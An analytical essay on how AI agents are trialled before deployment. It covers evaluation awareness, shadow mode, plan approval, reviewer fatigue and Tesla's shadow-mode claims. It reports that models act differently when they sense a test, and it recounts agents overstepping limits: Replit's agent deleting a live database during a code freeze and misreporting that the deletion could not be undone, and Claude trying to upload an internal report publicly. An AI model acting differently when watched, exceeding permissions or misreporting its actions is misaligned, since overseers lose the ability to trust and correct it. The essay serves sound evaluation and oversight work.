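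Other experiments differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. The result, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

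A small experiment on newer models found a much larger change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model took the shortcut in 7% of runs. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

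Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real Codex use. The models succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about its purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

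Developers now publish more about evaluation awareness, but less about its effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activations judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

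*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Shadow mode on real traffic avoids much of this problem, because the requests are real. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live use on all three measures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the test environment. If a customer's odd message makes the refund agent suspect a test, the same message would do so in live use, so the shadow result still represents live behaviour, but suspicion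 caused by the environment exists only in the trial.

Up to the first write, the shop can make the environment the same as in live use, with the same instructions, customer message and order record. The instructions shouldn't mention a trial, since peralice's result suggests that a single line about it could change the agent's behaviour.

After the agent's first write, the replies it receives can reveal the trial. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent simulated tool replies can reveal a test even when the conversation is real. A reply labelled "shadow" is an obvious clue, and so is a successful refund that never appears on the order. Later steps are therefore weaker evidence of how the agent would act live than its first decision, especially when the replies are fixed or invented. The shop can look for such clues by giving another model pairs of shadow and live records and asking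 which is which, as OpenAI did with its simulator. The shop would first need some live records, perhaps from a small canary release, and the other model could still miss a clue that the agent notices.

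## When people see the agent's plan and carry it out

Plan approval and advisory mode avoid the problem of missing or invented replies, because someone carries out the action and any reply from the payment company or the customer is real. However, the trial loses its independent human decision. When a staff member approves a $40 refund on order 1187, the shop learns that $40 looked acceptable to her once she saw it on her screen. It doesn't learn what she would have paid if she had started from the customer's photo.

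### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project, asks the user questions and writes a plan before changing anything. The products differ in how firmly they prevent changes during planning.

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined how plan mode works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He found that the editing tools were still available, though he had assumed that the mode made the tools read-only. Plan mode was mostly text added to the model's context: a rule against edits and other changes, a suggested sequence of phases, and recurring reminders. The plan was an ordinary text file, and the agent seemed to write it with the same editing tool that the rule barred it from using on anything else. So in December 2025, the restriction on edits depended largely on the model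 following instructions.

Anthropic now documents a firmer limit. Claude Code blocks edits to the user's source files until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. The rules for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, are looser because the agent needs some of them to explore. By default, a second model blocks commands it classifies as risky. If this classifier is off, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only set. Either way, allowed commands actually run, so planning can still have side effects.

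Other developers remove tools instead. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) write that Google's agent keeps only some of its tools while planning, so it can search and read a project but not modify it. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* lists file editing and the terminal as unavailable, but allows every tool the user has connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services. If one of those tools sends email, the agent can presumably send email while it plans. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes Codex's plan mode as a way to gather context and ask clarifying questions before implementation. For planning without any changes, it points users to a separate read-only setting.

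Claude Code shows the user its finished plan. The user can approve it and let the classifier review the agent's later actions, approve it and check each edit personally, or send the agent back with comments. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Codex has a similar step. A code change preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, adds a separate view of the plan and the question "Implement this plan?"

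Approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to another permission mode, whose general rules then determine what the agent may do. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, the first approval option also removes further prompts for the session. In auto mode, a classifier is supposed to block actions that go beyond the user's request. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, since the user can review them later in the project's history. The agent could therefore change a file that isn't in the plan. The plan itself can also change during the session in JetBrains' agent Junie, where *Plan Mode* describes it as a "living design document", whereas a saved Terraform plan is much stricter.

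A record of approved plans shows that users liked the agent's stated approach. To find out whether the agent followed it, someone has to compare the plan with the commands and edits that came afterwards.

### Pull requests

A pull request works the same way, except that approval comes at the end. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the code, and then asks for its changes to be merged into the main version. The reviewer sees each changed line and usually the results of automated tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a customer, Nuro, that runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning.

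Someone reviewing a pull request judges the actual change and can run it, while someone reviewing a plan judges a description. The merged code is the code the reviewer approved, unless someone adds to the branch after the approval. GitHub has a setting that withdraws approvals when this happens.

But a pull request holds back only the merge, and everything else the agent does while preparing it takes effect immediately. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Without that check, an engineer who read only the finished code the next morning would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

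Reviewing also takes time, and agents produce a lot to review. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. Models now do some of the reviewing too. OpenAI says Codex reviews every pull request at the company. If a person approves a change after reading a model's favourable review, it is recorded as a human approval, though the person may have contributed little to the decision.

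### Drafts for support staff and cards for operators

Freshworks describes a full trial for the email agent whose drafts appear to support staff as private notes. The company suggests limiting the agent to certain mailboxes or customer groups and running it for a set period, such as two weeks. Staff compare each draft with the reply they sent and can rate the draft. The administrator reviews the results and switches the agent to live mode when satisfied with the quality. Freshworks leaves the quality standard to the customer. The trial also holds back other actions. For example, when the timer for closing a quiet ticket runs out, the agent's closing message becomes a private note and the ticket stays open.

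The administrator would need to correct for the fact that this comparison can make the drafts look better than they are. One button copies the draft into the reply editor, and a worker who presses it and sends the text unchanged produces a perfect match, whether or not she read it closely. Staff can also stop the drafts on a ticket, and they would probably do this where the drafts are bad, so the worst cases would drop out early. The match rate would be more informative if the administrator separately counted the replies that staff wrote from scratch.

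*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that helps run product recommendation systems at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent diagnoses a problem, drafts an override, such as a new weight for an item, and posts it as a card in the company's chat program. Then the run pauses and its process exits. When an operator responds to the card, the software reloads the saved state, applies the decision and continues. The card also records who approved which action and when. Because the software continues after the approval, this is plan approval for one action at a time. The reported trial had 16 runs over eight days with test users, enough to show that the cards work but far too few to show how well operators judge the proposals.

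### How well people judge a plan

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on later judgments. In the refund shop, a staff member who sees a proposal for $40 will tend to ask whether $40 is reasonable. Without the proposal, she would have to ask what the customer should get, and she might have settled on a replacement lampshade. The refund and the lampshade can both be acceptable, so her approval doesn't show that she would have made the same choice.

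The best direct evidence on plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment with 248 people recruited online. Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, in a simulation where no real money moved. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could step in while the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the last could only watch.

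The agent's starting plan was flawed for three tasks and correct for three others. After the planning stage, each participant said whether they trusted the plan to give the right result. The researchers counted that judgment as correct if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

| Task | Starting plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly, by group | Right result when people only watched | Right result when people could edit and step in |
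|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted most plans, good or bad, so they appeared to judge the good ones well. The clearest example is the currency task, in which the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in a single step, but each main step became a single action, so the second transaction never happened. Although a tutorial had explained this format to participants, only 10 to 13% of those in the groups that could edit the plan ended up with the right result.

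The results for the other two flawed plans are not as bad as they look. When nobody intervened, the agent got the credit card payment right in 78% of cases, because a badly worded step didn't always lead to a wrong action. Participants who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, but the scoring counted their trust as a mistake.

Editing also made good plans worse. The average rating of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 out of 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent then set the alarms correctly less often. A company that treats every human correction as the right answer would sometimes be learning from edits that made the plan worse.

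A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result either. The agent still failed in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, the agent had a sound plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Participants who could step in during execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23% without changing the plan. If the refund shop could show staff only the agent's general approach or the actual payment, this result favours showing the payment.

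He and colleagues suspect that the plans persuaded people because they were tidy and complete. One participant admitted to mostly leaving the default plans alone because "they looked fine", and added that a couple clearly needed another look. But the experiment had no group that wrote a plan before seeing the agent's, so it can't show whether the agent's plans anchored people or the errors were simply hard to spot. The participants also had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and current agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining ones may be harder to see.

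### How often users approve, and for how long they look

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company's earlier post on building auto mode gave 93%. These figures are of little use by themselves, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. The important measure is how often people refuse the commands they should refuse.

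Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

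Anthropic ran this study in support of a feature it was about to make the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work may well be more careful, although people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The drop over the session is the more useful finding for planning a trial, because it compares testers working under the same conditions and because a real reviewer sees far more than 50 prompts a day.

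Suppose the refund shop's agent proposes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong ones and accepts everything else rejects about 14, so the approval rate is 98.6%. An agent with only 14 wrong decisions and a perfect reviewer would get the same rate. If the reviewer gets tired in the second month and catches fewer errors, the rate rises even though the agent hasn't changed.

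Some users also stop checking the agent's actions before they run. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

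Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. But people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions are also the ones it suits, so the change may partly reflect who stayed. Either way, the trial records fewer human judgments as users gain experience, because automatic approvals involve none. The same caution applies to Anthropic's estimate of how many tool calls have a person in the loop.

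Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of these rejections are probably requests for a small change, since the button for commenting on a plan also declines it. Still, people seem to read a plan more closely than a command that comes after dozens of others that day, which is a reason for the shop to ask for approval rarely and only where the answer matters. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because the keys that leave plan mode, Shift and Tab, approve the plan when pressed at the approval prompt.

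### What a reviewer can't check

Even an attentive reviewer works from what is on the screen. Before running a script, for example, a coding agent may show only the command that starts it, and the danger may be inside the file. Anthropic built its classifier to check the contents of any file that the agent has written and then tries to run, which few people would do when asked to approve a command.

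At Tencent, Ao and colleagues' agent found one item whose effective weight in the live recommendation system was 67 times lower than the value in the configuration table that operators could see. An operator asked to approve a small change to the configured value could not have known that this value had almost no connection to what customers were shown, so even a careful approval would have been worthless as a check.

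In the refund shop, the staff member can read the customer's message and look at the photo. If the agent's summary leaves out that the customer has already received a replacement, she will only find out by opening the order herself. In hidden shadow mode she opens the order anyway, because she has no summary to read.

The shop can test its reviewers with Anthropic's method by planting 50 plainly wrong proposals, such as a refund for twice the price of the item, and making sure the payments can't go through. If staff stop only seven of them, their approval of other proposals is weak evidence that those proposals were right. Staff who know about the planted cases will read more carefully for a while, so the shop would have to keep planting them. The shop could also hide the proposal in a random tenth of cases until the staff member has entered her own decision. This gives the shop an independent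 decision in those cases, but staff lose the time the drafts would have saved.

### What reviewers add

Reviewers also know things that a hidden trial doesn't record. Ao and colleagues kept the operator's approval step because some of the agent's diagnoses made sense in isolation but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also sometimes based decisions on unwritten information, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. An operator who declines a card can explain why right away, whereas a hidden trial would show only an unexplained disagreement, which an evaluator might well count as the operator's mistake.

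Corrections also tell developers more than a bare disagreement does. If a support worker inserts a draft and changes one sentence, the edit shows what was wrong with the draft. Freshworks compares the drafts with the final replies to find gaps in the articles that the agent relies on. Anthropic used refusals in a similar way to test its classifier. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, taken from sessions where the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 invented cases of data theft. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, and 52 is a small sample, but testing on the invented cases alone would have made the classifier look more reliable.

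These corrections come only from people who noticed something. They are useful for finding faults but a poor basis for counting them, because even with 52 refusals on record, the number of similar actions that went through is unknown.

The strongest argument for plan approval is that it can prevent harm during the trial. Hidden shadow mode does this too, but only by keeping the agent away from the work. Plan approval lets the agent do useful work while a person can still refuse its plans, which is valuable even if that person misses most errors.

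### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a service for creating and running programs in a browser. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him he couldn't undo the deletion, but he was able to recover the data.

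Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, and said it was working on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss the work with the agent without putting their code at risk.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the conversation, so the agent could still use the deletion tool. Five months later, Ronacher found that Claude Code's plan mode worked in roughly the same way. A planning-only mode that blocked the deletion tool would have kept the data safe while it was on, however the model behaved, and Lemkin could have kept working with the agent in the meantime.

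It would have helped less afterwards. By the agent's account, which deserves little trust, it ran the destructive command when a query unexpectedly came back empty. A plan written the day before would probably not have included that step, so Lemkin could have read the plan, found nothing wrong and approved it. The PocketOS agent improvised its deletion in much the same way. To catch an improvised action, a person has to see it before it runs and be alert enough to refuse it. Replit's separate databases don't depend on anyone's attention, so they would also protect a user after the plan is approved.

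## Tesla's shadow mode, as claimed and as documented

Since 2016 Tesla has described a way to test driving software before customers depend on it. The software makes decisions without acting on them while the owner drives, and the car reports back to the company. A person could not approve each decision individually, because a car in traffic adjusts its steering and speed many times a second. By early 2018 Tesla counted hundreds of thousands of customer cars in this programme, more than any other company testing self-driving cars in California could match. But nearly everything known about the programme comes from Tesla, which has used the term "shadow mode" for several different things.

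### Radar braking, September 2016

*Upgrading Autopilot* (Tesla, 2016) is an early description of shadow mode, though it doesn't use the term. It explains a change to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The cars' radar had until then supplemented the camera, and Tesla now wanted the radar to be able to trigger the brakes even when the camera had detected nothing.

The difficulty was false alarms, because metal reflects radar so strongly that the hollow bottom of a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle. Overhead signs and bridges are worse. If the road rises toward a sign or dips under a bridge, the car appears to be on a collision course, and GPS isn't accurate enough to show whether it will pass underneath. By the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake.

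Tesla planned for its cars to take no action at first and only note where the radar detected stationary objects. Each car would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a list of harmless locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly. The braking force would increase with the system's confidence that a collision was coming, reaching full force at about 99.99%.

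This fits the definition of shadow mode, with a gradual promotion at the end, and it is a good use of the method. If a driver passes under a sign at full speed and nothing happens, the log is enough to show that braking was unnecessary. The log would be much less informative about the benefit of automatic braking, since few drivers in any period meet a large obstacle that they fail to notice. It also couldn't show what happens when a car brakes for no reason with another car close behind. Tesla didn't say how rare false braking had to be, and Fortune (2016) could only repeat the company's phrase.

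### Musk's promise to regulators, October 2016

Five weeks later, Elon Musk announced that every new Tesla would have the hardware for full autonomy, as Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*. Until regulators and the public were ready, the self-driving system would run in shadow mode and gather data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Musk hoped to collect enough data to convince regulators, with statistical significance, that the system would prevent crashes and deaths. He said Tesla could let the system act only after that.

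According to a report carried by TechYes (2016), the car would record when it would have acted, so that Tesla could count false positives and false negatives. The company could check whether the software would have avoided a real accident, and look for accidents the software would have caused. Musk wanted to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars", and thought regulators would then be comfortable approving the system.

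Within two months, Tesla proposed testing one braking function against drivers' behaviour, and then a full self-driving system against the accident rate of human drivers. A car can log the first comparison almost automatically, but the second requires estimating the accidents the system would have had if it had been driving.

### The letters to California

Companies that test autonomous cars on California's public roads must report each year how often the autonomous mode had to be disengaged. In its letter to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2017, which autoevolution printed, Tesla reported no autonomous test driving on those roads, and therefore no disengagements.

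Tesla described shadow mode as its substitute. It wrote that it was the only company in the state's programme with a large fleet of customer cars, and that features ran in the background of these cars without controlling them, so it could compare self-driving features with both the existing Autopilot and "how drivers actually drive". Tesla added that such cars are not autonomous vehicles under California law. The trade press treated the letter as an account of a test programme, for example in *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018).

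The letter for 2019 was more detailed. In it, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams wrote that virtually all customers consent to having developmental features run silently in their cars, and that this lets Tesla see how the features perform before release. Tesla drove 12.2 autonomous miles on California's public roads that year, all in one run to record a demonstration. It had reported just over 500 for 2016.

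Both letters mention billions of miles, but that figure is the amount of driving data Tesla received from its fleet. Neither letter gives the distance over which a silent feature was making decisions, or how often its decisions differed from the driver's.

autoevolution suspected a motive for keeping the tests out of California. A public count of disengagements could have made Tesla look worse than rivals such as Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, at a time when Autopilot was a selling point. That is a guess, but the effect of the arrangement is plain. Silent testing in customers' cars didn't produce any public count of failures, whereas a test car in autonomous mode did. Electrek's writer was more sympathetic, and thought that Tesla could learn a great deal from the fleet without those test miles.

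### Collecting rare examples

The best account of what Tesla's engineers did with the fleet comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work and spoke publicly about it several times. Much of what he described was data collection.

Partly hidden stop signs are too rare for engineers to gather thousands of examples by driving around. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of one of Karpathy's explanations, describes how Tesla's engineers collected images of them from customers' cars instead. The engineers noticed that the box Autopilot drew around a sign behind foliage flickered on and off, which showed that it had trouble with such signs. They used the images they already had to train a rough detector for half-hidden signs, then sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images. This gave them tens of thousands of images to train on.

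A trigger, in Tesla's usage, is a condition that makes a car save and send a clip. By 2021 there were 221 of them, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, a summary of his talk at a computer vision conference that year. Some fired when two cameras disagreed about an object, or when the camera and the radar did. Others fired in situations people had judged difficult, such as entering or leaving a tunnel, or encountering a car with objects on its roof. When someone at the talk asked whether Tesla could automate the writing of triggers, Karpathy doubted it, because general triggers wouldn't represent the ways the system actually fails, and a person has to work out that tunnels are a problem.

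The rough stop-sign detector could be wrong half the time and still be worth sending out, since people can discard the useless images. But the returned clips are a poor guide to how often Autopilot fails, because Tesla asked for the hard cases. A folder with 10,000 misread stop signs could come from a system that misreads one sign in a hundred or one in a million. To estimate the rate, Tesla would also need a count of the signs the cars passed, or some clips chosen at random. An unanticipated failure that sets off none of the 221 triggers produces no clip.

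### Testing one component

Karpathy explained shadow mode in more detail at Tesla's investor event on self-driving in April 2019. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), the system learns to find its own inaccuracies, and Tesla then runs it in shadow mode. One of Karpathy's examples was a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in.

The cut-in network makes predictions on the road without influencing the car. A few seconds after each prediction, a simple program checks whether the other car did move into the lane, so the driver doesn't have to label anything. A predicted cut-in that doesn't happen is a false alarm, and a cut-in the network didn't predict is a miss.

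These are nearly ideal conditions for shadow mode, because the outcome can be observed whether or not the software acts. The other driver doesn't know that a network made a prediction, so the prediction can't change what he does. But the owner may notice the drifting car and close the gap or slow down, and the other driver may then change his mind. The network's prediction would count as a false alarm, even though it was right about his intention. This will happen more often once the car starts to act on its predictions.

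The most extensive example is Tesla's decision in 2021 to remove the radar and have a network judge distance and speed from the cameras alone. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team trained a network on an initial set of videos and installed it in customers' cars, where it ran without sending commands. The team could then compare its output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour. When the triggers fired, the team collected the clips, corrected the labels and retrained the network with the clips added to the training set. They also turned wrong predictions into permanent tests for later versions.

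They went through this loop seven times. The final set held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

Each of the three comparisons has a weakness. Tesla wanted to replace the older network, so a disagreement with it may reflect an improvement. The driver's behaviour is a crude signal of distance, because a driver who doesn't brake may have seen the object and judged it far enough away. Karpathy argued for removing the radar because the cameras had become a hundred times better and the radar was adding noise, which makes the radar a doubtful check on the cameras.

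Tesla got around this by labelling clips in hindsight. Its labelling software could run through a clip forwards and backwards, use networks too slow for a car, and take in radar data and human corrections. If an object is hard to place at 100 metres but obvious at 20, the software can work back to where it must have been. The labels are therefore more accurate than the car's estimates at the time, though Tesla's own staff and software produced them. Karpathy reported higher precision and recall for cameras alone than for cameras and radar together, and IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* attributes the claim that the new system is better to him.

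In 2016 Tesla used shadow-mode comparisons to give the radar more authority over the brakes, and in 2021 it used them as part of its case for removing the radar. The two decisions don't have to conflict, since the camera networks had improved enormously in between. But a shadow-mode comparison only ranks the versions that the engineers chose to compare, on the measure they chose. Even if a camera network beat the 2021 combination of camera and radar on average, a better radar might still help in fog.

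### Proving that the whole driver is safe

Musk's promise of October 2016 needs more than either of these. Suppose the car logs what a complete driving system would have done at every moment. An evaluator would find cases like these:

| What the log contains | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The software would have braked, the driver didn't, nothing happened | A false alarm | Whether the driver was lucky |
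| The software would have braked, the driver didn't, the car crashed | A crash the software might have avoided | Whether it would have braked early and hard enough |
| The driver braked, the software would not have | A missed hazard | Whether the software would have braked a second later |
| The software would have changed lanes, the driver stayed in lane | A difference in judgment | Whether the lane change would have ended in a crash |

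The driver's crashes are on record, but any crashes the software would have caused would be hidden in the last two rows, among the disagreements where nothing happened because a person was driving.

In an invented example, drivers in the fleet have 100 crashes over some distance, and the logs suggest the software would have avoided 60 of them. Over the same distance, the software would have done something riskier than the driver did on 5,000 occasions that ended harmlessly. If 1% of those choices would have led to a crash, the software would have 90 crashes, the 40 it couldn't prevent plus 50 new ones, and would be slightly safer than the drivers. If 2% would have, it would have 140 crashes and be much more dangerous. The record of the human drives contains the 60 and the 5,000 but not the percentage, so someone has to estimate it by simulation or by letting the software drive.

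The 60 avoided crashes alone would not prove that the software is safer, because it might also have caused crashes. Musk said that Tesla would look for accidents the software might have caused, but he didn't explain how. Serious crashes are also so rare that even a perfect comparison would need data from an enormous number of miles.

### Whether the mode Musk described existed

Tesla owners have argued for years about whether the shadow mode Musk announced exists. Some who gained access to the software in their own cars reported that Tesla ran targeted data campaigns, instructing cars to save certain recordings when particular conditions occurred. They found nothing that looked like a complete driving system running in the background and scoring itself against the driver, and they denied that the mode existed.

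Other owners cited Karpathy's talks in reply. They argued that a new network is running in shadow mode if it makes predictions on the road and has no effect on the car, even if it only predicts when other cars will cut in.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by the term. Karpathy described silent components in detail more than once, Tesla told a state authority in writing that it ran silent features, and the owners' data campaigns closely resemble Karpathy's triggers. None of this is evidence that Tesla silently ran a full driving system whose accident rate it could compare with a person's.

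There is also reason to doubt that such a driver could have existed in 2016, because Tesla had to build a complete system before it could run one silently. According to autoevolution, the new Autopilot was still largely worse in early 2018 than the first generation, which Tesla had developed with the supplier Mobileye. Software that struggled to match an older driver-assistance system could have run in the background, but its log would have been full of mistakes, and Tesla would have had little reason to show it to regulators.

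The owners' evidence is limited too, because they could inspect only the software versions on their own cars. Tesla might have sent a campaign or silent network to other cars or in a later update, so it remains unclear whether it ever ran something closer to Musk's description. Tesla could settle this by publishing what it ran and what it found.

### What Tesla publishes instead

Tesla doesn't appear to have published the comparison that Musk promised, or any table of how often a silent feature matched what drivers did. Its letters to California contain no results. In his talks, Karpathy showed example clips, gave the size of the training set and claimed that the new network did better than the old one.

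Tesla now bases its safety case on cars in which the software is driving. Its Full Self-Driving feature, offered since 2020 and now with "Supervised" in its name, steers, changes lanes, handles junctions and follows a route, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's safety page compares collision rates with this system switched on against those of manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features such as automatic braking, and against an estimated US average.

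The estimated average is the weaker comparison. Tesla divides the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. The government data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company takes the proportions from its own manually driven cars and applies them to the national figure. The highway estimate therefore partly reflects Tesla drivers.

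The comparison between Teslas is better, and Tesla's submission for European approval goes into much more detail on it. Of the eight studies that Tesla lists in the overview of Tesla's *Article 39*, named after the EU rule on exemptions for new technology, none is a shadow comparison. The main ones are these:

| Study | What Tesla compared or tested | Result Tesla reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet collisions | The system switched on, against manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 40–69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road |
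| Warning signs | The same two groups | 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking |
| Engineering fleet | Over 793,000 miles in eight European countries | No collisions due to the system's performance |
| Fixed routes | Over 230,000 tests, such as a roundabout or crosswalk, in six European cities | Pass rate above 99%, no safety-critical events |

In the fleet studies, owners decide when to switch the system on. If they use it on clear afternoons and drive themselves through snow and roadworks, its collision rate will be lower even if it drives no better than they do. Tesla acknowledges this. It separates the results by road type but can't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, and it says they are associations that don't establish cause. Tesla is less careful on its safety page, where it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

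The collision rate also measures the software and the driver together. If the car starts to turn into a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, the rate doesn't count the software's error. Tesla itself argues that regulators shouldn't judge the system by its manoeuvres alone, because the driver's ability to take over is part of what makes it safe. That is reasonable for a product that requires a driver, but it also means that a 69% reduction can't show what would happen without one.

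In shadow mode the software's mistakes have no consequences, so the evaluator has to guess what they would have been. Under supervised driving the mistakes can have real consequences, but the driver prevents some of them. Collision rates alone don't account for these prevented consequences, so it would help to count the driver's interventions and judge what each one prevented.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, accepted the supervised evidence and approved the system on 10 April 2026, with provisional validity in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reports that the programme included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and over 4,500 test-track scenarios. The RDW stressed that it had approved a driver-assistance system and that the driver remains legally responsible.

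RDW published more about its reasoning in June, after the infrastructure minister had to explain the approval in parliament. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW states that it analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected data of its own. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* that RDW's experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis. They compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas that lacked it but already met European safety rules.

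That baseline matters because much of the benefit over an old car comes from automatic braking, which new cars in Europe must have anyway. *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asks the RDW to publish proof of benefits beyond those of the mandatory emergency braking and lane-keeping systems. An authority's re-run of the numbers is a much better check than a company's own page, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis.

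Musk was right that regulators could become comfortable with the system, but they became comfortable with a version that had a responsible driver, and the evidence was mostly about that version in use.

### A virtual car beside the real one

In 2015 Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published a method called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, which Winner and Cheng Wang later developed further. In this method, a person drives a car with the sensors and software of an automated one, but the software is not connected to the steering or brakes. Instead, it controls a virtual car in a computer model of the surroundings, built from the real sensors' data.

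This differs from a log of proposed actions because a virtual car carries them out. If the software brakes, the virtual car slows down and the software chooses its next action from the new position. An evaluator can then compare the real and virtual drives through the same traffic, for example by checking how close each car came to others. A near miss for the virtual car where the real one had plenty of room is a reason to examine the software.

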